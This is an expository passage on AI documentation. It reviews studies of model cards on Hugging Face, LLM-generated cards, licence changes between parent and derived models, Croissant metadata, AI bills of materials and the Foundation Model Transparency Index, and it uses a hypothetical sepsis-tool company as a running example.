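Language models can now read a project's files and write a model card in minutes. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested this on 48 models from the public repository Hugging Face. They removed each model's existing card and gave the remaining files, plus the research paper if there was one, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They required it to cite a source for every statement and to write "Insufficient information" where the files had no answer.

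A panel of language models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, then compared the cards with the files. It found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. The other 22 had one to three incorrect sections, usually one. In about 60% of the errors, the card didn't match the source it cited, for example on the size of a dataset. Another 23% were guesses without support in the files. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

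The blank sections are more informative. Toma and colleagues counted them in the original cards, after sorting the text into a standard template, and in the generated ones:

| Section | Blank in original cards, out of 48 | Blank in generated cards, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| How the developers prepared the evaluation data | 36 | 20 |
| How they prepared the training data | 20 | 7 |
| Which datasets they used for training | 3 | 17 |
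| Licence | 14 | 25 |
| Recommendations for users | 3 | 11 |
| Test results for combinations of groups | 44 | 41 |

The generated cards often described how developers had prepared their data, which many developers had left out of their own cards. This is progress on the problem of scattered facts. But 17 of the generated cards left the training datasets blank, compared with three of the originals. Gemini may have missed some of these datasets, but in other cases the information was probably recorded only in the original card, which the researchers had removed. Nearly all cards of both kinds lacked results for combinations of groups, most likely because few developers had run those tests.

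Research papers made a large difference. Only 26 of the models had one, and when the researchers withheld it, the generator couldn't explain the choice of training data for any of those 26. Most projects would provide the generator with even less information. Toma and colleagues chose their sample from the 1,000 most popular of 944,178 models and kept only those with long cards, while many other models have no card. Their accuracy check also counts a card as correct when it repeats a mistake in the files.

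The researchers built a second tool to rearrange existing cards, and told the language model to add nothing. The model still added or distorted information about intended users in 15 of the 48 cards, for instance by listing "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" when the original card named only some of these groups or none. The ethics section also needed corrections in 15 cards. People find these sections hard to fill in too, but when they leave one blank, readers can at least see that something is missing.

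*MetaGAI* tests card writing on a much larger scale, with 2,541 entries, each combining a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. Language models wrote reference cards from all three sources, and ten models then wrote cards from the paper alone. A panel of language models gave the best of the ten, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, 4.55 out of 5 for its model cards and 4.30 for its data cards. It filled in 79% of the fields in the reference model cards and 70% of those in the reference data cards. On average, the ten models filled in more than 70% of the fields for explicit facts, such as a model's basic details, but less than half of those for ethical considerations and maintenance.

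The researchers give two reasons for these gaps. The models seem to overlook facts in long documents, since access to all three sources barely improved the cards. The amount of information in the reference cards also explained 31% of the variation in completeness. Better models can fix the first problem, but they can't supply information that was never recorded. The benchmark can't measure such omissions, because its reference cards also come from existing documents. A model's card for the sepsis tool could therefore get a perfect score without mentioning the farm workers whom neither hospital treated.

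A language model with access to the company's contracts and old emails might help the data scientist answer the question about notifying patients by finding the hospitals' forms in minutes. If nobody at the company kept the forms, the best it can do is write "Insufficient information" and suggest whom to ask. The worst result would be a fluent but unsupported statement that patients received notice in line with hospital policy. *MetaGAI* calls for people to check generated cards before anyone relies on them. Checking a card takes less time than writing one, but it still requires somebody who knows the facts.

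## Hugging Face: voluntary cards on a public model repository

Toma and colleagues tested automatic drafting on 48 models from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model or dataset for others to download. The site offers every publisher a card template but makes almost nothing compulsory. It hosts millions of models, so it is the largest natural test of a voluntary documentation standard.

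### How the site works

Hugging Face started in 2016 as a language-technology company. Its public platform, the Hub, took the idea of model cards from Mitchell and colleagues, according to *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023). Each model has its own repository, a folder that keeps a record of every change to its files. If the publisher adds a text file called README.md, the site displays it on the model's page as the card. The file can begin with a machine-readable header for facts such as the licence, the training datasets and the existing model the publisher started from, and the rest is free text.

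The template suggests sections on topics such as training, evaluation, uses and limitations. Publishers can rename these sections, leave them blank or upload a model without any card, and nobody has to approve the text. Checking every card by hand would hardly be possible. Publishers created 1,145,805 models in 2025, or more than 3,000 a day, according to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), a study of machine-readable parts lists for AI products.

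### The baseline from 2022

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 had a card. The paper gives the share as 44.2% in its main text and 42.8% in a figure caption; the counts support 42.8%. The researchers, some of whom worked at Hugging Face, then used keywords to find out which sections each card contained:

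| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Publishers usually described how they had trained the model, but seldom how well it worked or where it failed. Only about 7.5% of all models, including those without cards, had a section on limitations, and only 30% of those sections discussed the limits of the data. Newer cards were also less likely to cover limitations, with the share falling by almost 0.3 percentage points a week after adjusting for the type of model.

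Of more than 32,000 cards, 639 had a section on environmental impact, and most of these sections appear to have been generated automatically. In 542 of them, the text matched the standard wording of Hugging Face's own model-building tools. A person may have written the other 97.

### Share of models and share of downloads

Models with cards made up 42.8% of the total but received 90.5% of the downloads, so the average model with a card had about 13 times as many downloads as the average model without one.

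Most publishers had not adopted the standard. Only 42.8% of models had a card, and only 31% of the accounts with a model on the site had published one. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so people who downloaded a model could nearly always have read a card for it. But these figures don't measure how often a card contained what the reader needed. Even among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 61 had cards with no section on limitations.

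Well-staffed laboratories may produce both better models and better cards, which could explain the link between cards and downloads. To test whether cards themselves attract users, Liang and colleagues ran a trial. They chose 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models, each with no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a new card of about 600 words for each model. The team added 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the following week, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. To allow for general changes in traffic, they made the same comparison for 92 similar models whose cards they didn't change.

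In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with a margin of error from 10.6% to 47.5%, while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because the holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and affected the comparison models too. Since only one batch showed an effect, it remains unclear whether cards increase downloads. Even if they do, more downloads wouldn't prove that anyone had made a better choice because of the card.

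The trial gives better evidence of how much work documentation takes. The employee spent an average of 40 minutes on each card, despite writing about other people's models. Much of the information must have been available already, and these popular models lacked someone with time to write it down.

### Dataset cards

The imbalance is even greater for datasets. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, counted 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card file, but 6,578 of the files were empty, so only 30.9% of datasets had a card with any text. These datasets received 95.0% of downloads. However, 82 datasets accounted for 80% of all downloads, so the 95.0% figure largely reflects the documentation habits of a few dozen well-known projects.

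Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had something in all five sections of the template, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. But a section counts as complete however short it is. In the top 100 cards, only 2.1% of the text was in the section on social impact, biases and other limitations. Publishers also added material they thought readers would want. A third of all the cards had a usage section, which the template didn't include.

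### Publishers and users in 2026

Cards have since become more common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models. Cards still emphasise technical detail. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, but over 80% had nothing on how to interpret its outputs.

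*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who build such models into software on GitHub. The two groups differed significantly on where 16 of 20 kinds of information belonged. For instance, 67.5% of publishers put training settings in the README file, whereas 42% of users expected them in a separate configuration file, which makes the training easier to repeat. Users can therefore miss information that publishers have recorded.

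Some of this mismatch may only be terminology, because on Hugging Face the README and the model card are the same file. The survey treats them as different places and reports that most publishers put test results in the README, while users more often look in the model card.

Only 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models. When asked about obstacles, 64.1% said deadlines always or often prevented full documentation, compared with 38.5% for the difficulty of capturing every detail and only 12.8% for competition. These answers support the explanation that authors lack time or facts. But people who give their models away are probably less secretive than most developers, and only 5% to 7% of those invited took part.

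When publishers leave out information, users search for it on GitHub and in research papers, run their own tests or switch to another model. Asked which changes would help most, users put a compulsory card template first, whereas publishers preferred standard rules for naming models. One user pointed out that Hugging Face already has a card format, so enforcing it would be "a small step". But the empty dataset cards suggest that if the site required a file without checking its contents, publishers might submit blank ones.

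### Cards as a means of controlling open-weight models

Most large open models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the model, while the training data and code usually remain private. The developer generally can't monitor what people do with their copies, so any influence it has over their use depends largely on the information and conditions it publishes with the model.

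In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 425 had an explicit licence, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists what people must not do with the model. The researchers found safety information for 376 models, but they searched by keyword, so fewer cards probably had useful information. Many cards warned that the model might produce harmful content but didn't describe any tests or the conditions under which its safeguards fail.

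The researchers propose a standard safety card that would list the earlier models that influenced the new one, including any whose outputs were used to train it, and report how the new model behaves under realistic attempts at misuse. Because a card alone is not binding, they also want the model's licence to incorporate its use policy. Standard open-source licences grant such broad rights that they can conflict with restrictions published elsewhere.

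Chae and colleagues consider the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often cost a lot and inform hardly anyone. They reply that model cards are for skilled developers rather than ordinary consumers. Skilled readers can understand more, but studies of derived models show that developers often disregard even the licence.

### What gets lost between one model and the next

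Many publishers start from somebody else's model. They may fine-tune it (train it further on new data), merge it with another model, or quantise it (store its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper computers). Others then build on the result. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants in a family tree of five generations.

Suppose the sepsis company also wants to analyse nurses' notes. Its engineer finds a quantised copy of a medical model that somebody fine-tuned from a general language model. To judge whether it suits her patients, she needs to know which data went into each stage. She also needs the terms attached to the models and data, and the exact version each publisher started from.

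Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derived models had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". A short card can be adequate if it links to a good one for the parent, but 40% of the publishers and 45% of the users in the survey by Ajibode and colleagues said that undocumented base models, the original models from which others are derived, made it hard to trace a model's origins. Fewer than a third of either group had traced a model further back than its immediate parent.

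The link to the training data is often missing too. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) started with 152,246 models, most of which had at least one "like" from a user. They could link only 39,942 of them (26%) to an identifiable training dataset, even when they included datasets named by a model's ancestors. If a developer trains a model on text generated by another company's model, the header may name no parent, in which case the engineer can't tell where the model's behaviours came from, such as which questions it refuses to answer.

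The header also doesn't show which version of the parent a model came from, since it identifies the parent by publisher and name. The parent's repository keeps a history of changes, but whoever fine-tunes the model doesn't have to record which version they used. If the parent's publisher later corrects a flaw, the engineer can't tell from the header whether her copy contains the correction. Publishers in the survey wanted compulsory version numbers that show what kind of change each new release makes.

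Licences often change as well. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found a difference in 15% of them. The changes were mostly to less restrictive terms. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the same agreement, which prohibits certain uses. When a model derived from Gemma had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such restrictions.

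*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from datasets to models to finished applications. Only 20.7% of non-commercial licences on datasets carried over to the models trained on them. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones, which allow almost any use. Not every change breaks the law, since an application's own code can have a different licence from the model inside it. Courts are also still deciding when developers may train on copyrighted data without permission. But someone who reads only the application's licence may never learn of the earlier restrictions.

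Even permissive licences require anyone who passes on the work to include the licence text and the copyright notice. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that 95.8% of the models labelled with such a licence didn't include its text. Where a model did have both the text and the notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it preserved the notice. By contrast, 74.2% of the applications had both for their own code, which was all hosted on GitHub. Software developers have long included a licence file with their code, but this habit has mostly not spread to Hugging Face, where people tend to fill in the licence field without adding the file.

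### Whether good cards for popular models are enough

A defender of the voluntary system could argue that popular models have adequate cards and that the others hardly matter. The second point is probably true of most of them. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at 967,002 models that were at least six months old and above a minimum size, and found that 93% had no more than one like. At 40 minutes per card, writing cards for the roughly 613,000 models that lacked one in Laufer and colleagues' count would take more than 200 years of full-time work, nearly all of it on models that few people use.

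Popular models also tend to have longer cards. Among the remaining 66,909 models, Wu and colleagues compared the 10% with the most downloads with the bottom 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. The groups overlap so much that a randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen model from the other group only about 65% of the time. The study measured features such as length, code examples and links, but didn't test whether the cards gave adequate warnings.

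Popularity is even more weakly related to safety information. Among the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords in a card. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to have many of these keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. Users evidently download models whether or not the cards cover these topics, so developers have little commercial reason to improve the cards.

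Popular models have become less transparent about their training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week and that together accounted for about half of all downloads. In 2022, 79.3% of downloads in this group went to models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available. By 2025, the share had dropped to about 39%. The paper attributes the trend partly to the growing commercial value of models, which gives developers more reason to restrict access.

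This fits the explanation that companies gain by withholding information, although few publishers in the survey by Ajibode and colleagues mentioned competition. Most respondents published no more than five models a year, and the large companies behind many of the most popular models may have different reasons.

Popular models and derived models also overlap, contrary to the reply's assumption. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that mainly repackage other developers' models, for example by quantising them, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. Many ordinary users therefore also lack the information that is lost when one model is derived from another.

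Finally, downloads are a poor measure of how much a model matters. Some are made by software, with no human reader involved. The program vLLM, for instance, automatically downloads a small, old language model as part of its own testing. A hospital may download a specialised model once and use it on every patient it admits, but that model counts as a single download in the 90.5% figure.

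## Croissant and AI bills of materials: machine-readable documentation

Someone has to write each prose card on Hugging Face, and many cards have gaps. For hundreds of thousands of datasets, the site also automatically generates a Croissant file, which describes the dataset in fixed, machine-readable fields. Supporters hope that such formats will scale where prose has not, because software can do much of the writing and reading.

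### What a Croissant file holds

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops shared tools for machine learning, introduced Croissant in March 2024. The format extends schema.org, a vocabulary that websites already use to describe their contents to search engines. It leaves the data files themselves unchanged. The paper that introduced it, *Croissant* (2024), divides a description into four layers. The entries below are invented for the sepsis data:

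| Layer | What it holds | Entry for the sepsis data |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset metadata | Name, version, licence, creators | "Sepsis admissions", version 2.1, research use only |
| Resources | Location, format and size of each file, often with a hash | `admissions.csv`, 48 megabytes |
| Structure | Name and type of each column | `age`, whole number; `hospital`, text |
| Machine-learning use | Which rows are for training or testing, and what the model should predict | Test on 2023 admissions; predict `sepsis` |

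A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. Each entry in the Croissant file is a labelled value, such as `"dataType": "sc:Integer"` for age. Because every dataset has the same labels, common training software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow can load the data without a custom program for each dataset.

### Files that write themselves

When an author uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML or Harvard Dataverse, the repository reads the files and generates the Croissant description, which the author may never look at. These descriptions aren't always right. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of Hugging Face and Kaggle for seven datasets and found ID numbers recorded as text and no description of the structure of some medical signals.

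The sepsis company probably couldn't use these repositories, because its agreements with the hospitals are likely to forbid uploading patient records. For data that can't be uploaded, Al Attrach and colleagues built a tool that runs on the data owner's computer. It goes through a folder, calculates the size and hash of each file, works out the file's structure using a separate reader for each format, and checks the finished description. The tool took 13 seconds to describe one version of MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, whereas writing a Croissant file by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes even for a much smaller dataset. In a test on 25 datasets from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, it produced valid files for 24. Its data types agreed with those in the dataset authors' own files for 97.9% of the fields that both contained.

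Omar Benjelloun and Elena Simperl, who co-chair the Croissant working group, said in a 2025 interview with MLCommons that they developed the format with the repositories and the makers of loading tools, so both datasets and software were ready when it launched. This avoided the problem that held back Data Cards, which each needed someone willing to write them.

Estimates of the number of datasets covered vary. The interview gave over 700,000 in February 2025, and MLCommons (2026) still gave 700,000 a year later. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that helped write the latest version, counts more than 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. Neither organisation explains its count. These figures mostly reflect how many datasets the repositories' software has processed, and are weak evidence of how many authors decided to document their work.

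### The responsible-AI fields

*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes an extension to Croissant that adds many of the subjects datasheets cover, such as how people collected and labelled the data, known biases and suitable uses. *CroissantMiner* counts 20 responsible-AI fields and ten core ones in the current version. Many of the 20 hold ordinary prose, so a program can find the paragraph on biases in every file, but comparing those paragraphs is much harder. The free-text answers in the EU's template for training-data summaries are difficult to compare for the same reason.

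Croissant 1.1, released in February 2026, lets software use more of this information. Authors can link a dataset to its sources and to each processing step, and add standard tags for permitted uses, such as "General Research Use". MLCommons expects AI agents to read these tags and check whether a proposed use is allowed. For the sepsis data, the check would work only if somebody had read the hospitals' consent forms and chosen the right tag.

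NeurIPS has gradually made Croissant compulsory for dataset papers. It recommended a Croissant file in 2024 and required one in 2025. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* complained that the 2025 rules still mainly emphasised descriptive metadata. In May 2026 the chairs of the conference's dataset track added a requirement for responsible-AI information (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). Authors must now cover eight subjects:

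- limitations
- biases
- personal or sensitive information
- uses for which the data are valid
- social impact
- whether any of the data are synthetic
- source datasets
- how people or software collected, labelled and processed the data

NeurIPS warns authors in its hosting guidelines that repositories fill in only the core fields, so authors have to complete the rest themselves. Reviewers check that those fields are filled in, and a paper that leaves them blank may be rejected. This is more enforcement than any voluntary card has had. But reviewers can't easily tell whether an entry is true. If the sepsis company wrote "none known" under biases, a reviewer who had never seen the hospitals' records would have little reason to object.

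The requirement also creates work. *CroissantMiner* cites a survey taken after the 2025 conference, in which 16% of authors reported difficulties with their submission, mainly with hosting the data or generating the Croissant file. Some authors had file types that the format couldn't describe. NeurIPS's *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ* allowed them to submit a general description and a list of files instead.

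### How often authors have the answers

Nobody appears to have published how often the responsible-AI fields are filled in across live Croissant files. The closest evidence, in *CroissantMiner*, comes from the research papers that introduce datasets. Human annotators checked 102 of these papers and found that 35.6% of the responsible-AI values were missing, compared with 11.9% of the core values.

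In the full set of 602 papers, most of which only a language model had read, over 90% discussed uses and limitations, but fewer than 25% gave the data collection period or explained what data were missing. Researchers routinely write about limitations, but dates and missing records are easy to leave out. Most of these datasets were popular and all had a paper, so gaps in documentation are probably larger for ordinary uploads.

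The researchers also tested whether language models could fill in the fields from the papers. The best of 24 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.71 out of 1. Newer models would probably do better, but scores were lower for papers that contained less of the required information. A paper's length made no measurable difference.

Even a short, fixed field can be ambiguous. Annotators agreed slightly less often than chance would predict on whether the "publisher" entry was correct. Some thought the publisher was the site hosting the dataset, while others thought it was the conference or the authors' university. A search of this field would therefore return a mix of hosting sites, conferences and universities.

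### A parts list for AI systems

A Croissant file describes one dataset, while an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, lists the data, models and software that make up an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that companies use, for example, to find which of their products contain a component with a newly discovered security flaw. The sepsis tool's AIBOM would list the records from the two hospitals, the language model that reads nurses' notes, its parent models and the supporting software, each with its version and licence. If a parent model turned out to be faulty, the engineer could see at once whether the tool used the affected version, which she often can't tell from a Hugging Face card.

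The two dominant formats for bills of materials are SPDX and CycloneDX. Companies often prefer SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, for tracking licences and origins. CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, is more popular for managing security flaws.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers extended SPDX to cover AI. Over 90 people took part in 82 meetings, and the extension came out in April 2024. They considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, although the paper's breakdown of 20 for models and 18 for datasets adds up to 38. Only 11 are compulsory, because the group put adoption ahead of completeness and required only the information that projects were most likely to have already. This makes the standard easier to follow, but a valid AIBOM may contain little that wasn't already available.

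The two formats also differ in what they cover. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared its list of security facts with both and found minimal overlap with CycloneDX. Neither format explicitly covered some of the evidence the paper treated as important, such as results of security tests on a running model.

### Trying to produce one for real models

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, the largest test so far, ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator collects what it can from a model's page and files and writes an AIBOM in the CycloneDX format.

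| Field | Share of AIBOMs that had it |
|---|---|
| Required fields | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The perfect score for required fields means very little, because all four fields describe the document itself and the generator fills them in. They are the name of the format, its version, a serial number and the version of the AIBOM.

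The zeros are misleading too. Most Hugging Face cards already had a training section in 2022, so it's hard to believe that no publisher had described training by 2026. More likely, the generator failed to transfer the text to the right field. The researchers acknowledge that the generator's limitations may have affected which fields appeared.

An earlier study cited in *ES-Trace* (2026) ran into the same problem, and attributed 99.18% of the missing fields in its AIBOMs to information that was either absent from the model card or in a section the tool didn't use. That figure combines publishers' omissions with the tool's failures, which need different remedies. *ES-Trace* adds that such tools don't check whether the missing facts are in documents the card refers to.

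Publishers' habits also matter, because most of the information in an AIBOM still depends on someone having written a decent model card. AIBOMs included technical limitations for 49.0% of models whose pages listed both a research paper and a dataset, compared with 7.2% of models whose pages listed neither.

AI bills of materials had not been widely adopted by 2026, according to Ajibode and colleagues. In their survey, only about 14% of model publishers and a similar share of users had used software to trace a model's origins, and they complained that the tools were unreliable. Users ranked compulsory disclosure of parent models and training dependencies among the most useful changes, so a lack of demand isn't the main obstacle.

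### What software can and can't record

Generators that rely on model cards repeat whatever the publisher wrote. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by recording the facts during training. Developers submit their data, starting model and settings to a platform, which trains the model. The platform calculates a hash for every file, records the software it used and adds a digital signature to the AIBOM. Anyone with the files can later check that they match, so a developer can't secretly swap one dataset for another in the record.

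Developers can't run their own code, because they could use it to falsify the record. The prototype handles only a few simple kinds of model and isn't ready for commercial use.

Taken together, these projects give a fairly clear picture of what can be automated:

| Fact | Can software record it? |
|---|---|
| File sizes, formats, hashes and columns | Yes, from the files |
| Data, settings and software used in training | Yes, if it observes the training |
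| Licence | It can copy the publisher's choice, but can't tell whether the publisher had the right to make it |
| Parent models and source datasets | Only if it observes their use or somebody declares them |
| Consent, purpose, missing groups and known harms | No, somebody has to supply them |

For the sepsis data, software could record a column with two hospital codes, but not which patients were missing. A hash would prove that the engineer and the regulator had the same records, but it wouldn't show whether the patients had agreed to share them. Al Attrach and colleagues accept this limit and say that datasheets and Data Cards are still needed to explain how people collected the data and whom they included.

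### The case for thin records

Simperl, who defends these formats, said in the MLCommons interview that good metadata would "almost certainly require some manual effort", and suggested a campaign to write excellent records for the 100 most popular datasets. In the meantime, even a sparse record is useful. Google's dataset search engine can find a dataset from its Croissant file. Two hospitals can compare the structure of their records without sharing patient data, a task that used to require a custom program at each site. When Al Attrach and colleagues removed a file and renamed a column in test datasets, an automatic check against the Croissant file caught both changes before training began.

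These benefits go mainly to engineers. Like the tick-boxes on a Data Card, a search wouldn't tell the rural hospital's buyer whether a dataset included patients like hers.

Fixed fields could help indirectly by making gaps in documentation easy to count. A regulator or a conference could list every dataset with nothing under "biases" in seconds, but would have to read prose cards to find the same gap. This works only if unknown fields stay blank, and automatic tools tend to fill them. In the study of Hugging Face models, 99.99% of the AIBOMs had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained anything more than placeholder text.

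## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: scoring companies on the same questions

Software can count the blank fields in a Croissant file, but the largest AI developers describe their models mostly in prose, under their own headings. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index by checking each company's descriptions for gaps, using the same 100 questions. A foundation model is a large model that developers can build into many products, roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose AI model.

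*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, came out in December 2025. It scored 13 companies, which averaged just under 41 points out of 100. The average had been 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

Much of the rise and fall in these figures comes from changes to the Index itself, although some companies did open up for a few months and then become secretive again.

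### How a company earns a point

A company scores either one point or none on each question, or indicator. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model and its release, including test results, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company deals with misuse.

One indicator is whether the company has disclosed the size of its training data. A rough figure is enough, such as "4 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). IBM passed by stating that it had trained its Granite models on 12 trillion tokens, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. OpenAI failed, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the model o3, lists the data size as "Not disclosed".

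Companies can earn some points by explaining why they can't answer. IBM's contract with one data supplier, Webhose, forbids it to reveal what it paid, and IBM got the point for stating this. A developer that rents its computers can get the point for energy use by stating what information it lacks and why. This rewards companies for making clear whether they lack information or are withholding it, which NTIA found hard to tell from published model cards.

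In 2025 the researchers invited 23 companies to complete a report within four to six weeks. Seven did, and the researchers wrote reports for another six from public documents. Two researchers then independently scored all the answers and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies had a week to respond to their provisional scores, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. Scores rose by almost 10 points on average, mainly because of the companies' corrections and new disclosures.

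For the six companies that hadn't submitted reports, an AI agent searched the same public sources as the researchers. On average, it found relevant information for 13 indicators per company that the researchers had missed, and missed information for eight. The researchers still had to remove irrelevant results. The rural hospital's buyer has little chance of finding information that specialists overlook after weeks of work.

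Companies earn points for giving specific answers, and the researchers don't audit the companies' data to check that those answers are correct. The researchers can also be lenient about which model an answer describes. They scored IBM for Granite 3.3, but accepted a figure for the computing power used to train Granite 3.0 8B. The two versions may share much of their training, but a reader who sees only the score wouldn't know that the figure is for a different version. The Stanford institutes behind the Index have partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the scores.

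### What companies leave out

The 2025 scores vary widely by topic:

| Topic | Average share of available points |
|---|---|
| Size, languages and subjects of the training data, and outside access to it | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Which products, companies and governments use the model | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
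| Risks | 32% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Release, versions and terms of use | 69% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

Companies are most open about rules and safeguards, which they need to communicate to customers anyway, and least open about training data. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for disclosing the properties of their training data, and only IBM named the suppliers of its licensed data.

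Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Wan and colleagues point out that many companies publish a model card or technical report that leaves out these facts.

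Suppose the sepsis company's engineer is choosing a language model to read nurses' notes. She can learn from IBM's report that about 6% of the documents IBM acquired for training concerned health, and that about 80% of the text, not counting code, was in English. IBM measured these shares before deciding how much of each source to use, so they only approximate what the model learned from. OpenAI gave no figures, so she can't compare its training data with IBM's.

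The total score would help her less than these individual answers because every indicator counts equally. A company gets as much credit for naming the software that collects its web pages as for describing the subjects its data cover.

### Why the three averages don't form a series

For the first edition, the researchers searched public documents from ten companies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the same 100 indicators but covered 14 companies, which submitted their own reports. On average, companies published new information for 16.6 indicators, so much of the 21-point rise in the average score came from asking them directly. The public gained this information, but the rise doesn't show that companies' ordinary model cards had improved.

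Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 index, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only nine stayed the same. The set of companies also changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Their average fell by five or six points, compared with 17 points for the Index as a whole. About two-thirds of the overall fall therefore comes from the change in which companies were scored. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points, while the five companies that dropped out had averaged more than 60.

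Even the remaining third is not all due to companies disclosing less. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that don't write their own reports tend to score lower. In 2025 such companies averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for those that did. The gap exists partly because a company can reveal facts that outsiders can't find, but companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive in general.

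For the seven companies that submitted reports in both years, the average score fell by less than two points, but some individual scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells language models to businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. The new questions also affected these scores, since some were stricter than before and others were easier. For example, companies were asked for their five largest data sources instead of all of them.

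The scores therefore can't show how much of the fall was due to reduced disclosure. The best evidence that some companies became less open comes from comparing their answers to similar questions. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs reported a training set of 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

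The question about data size barely changed, so IBM's answers can also be compared. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) gives 2.5 trillion tokens for the earlier Granite model, about a fifth of the later figure.

The researchers had good reasons to change the other questions. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation", which is true of all language models. The old list also had no indicators for training data written by other models, which has since become much more important. If they had kept the list, companies could have scored well by answering outdated questions.

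Any standard for transparency documents faces this conflict. Changes to the Data Cards template made it harder to compare datasets, just as changes to the Index's questions make it harder to compare years. Scoring the nine returning companies on both the old and new indicators would have linked the two editions, but it would have added a lot of work to a project that already took a year.

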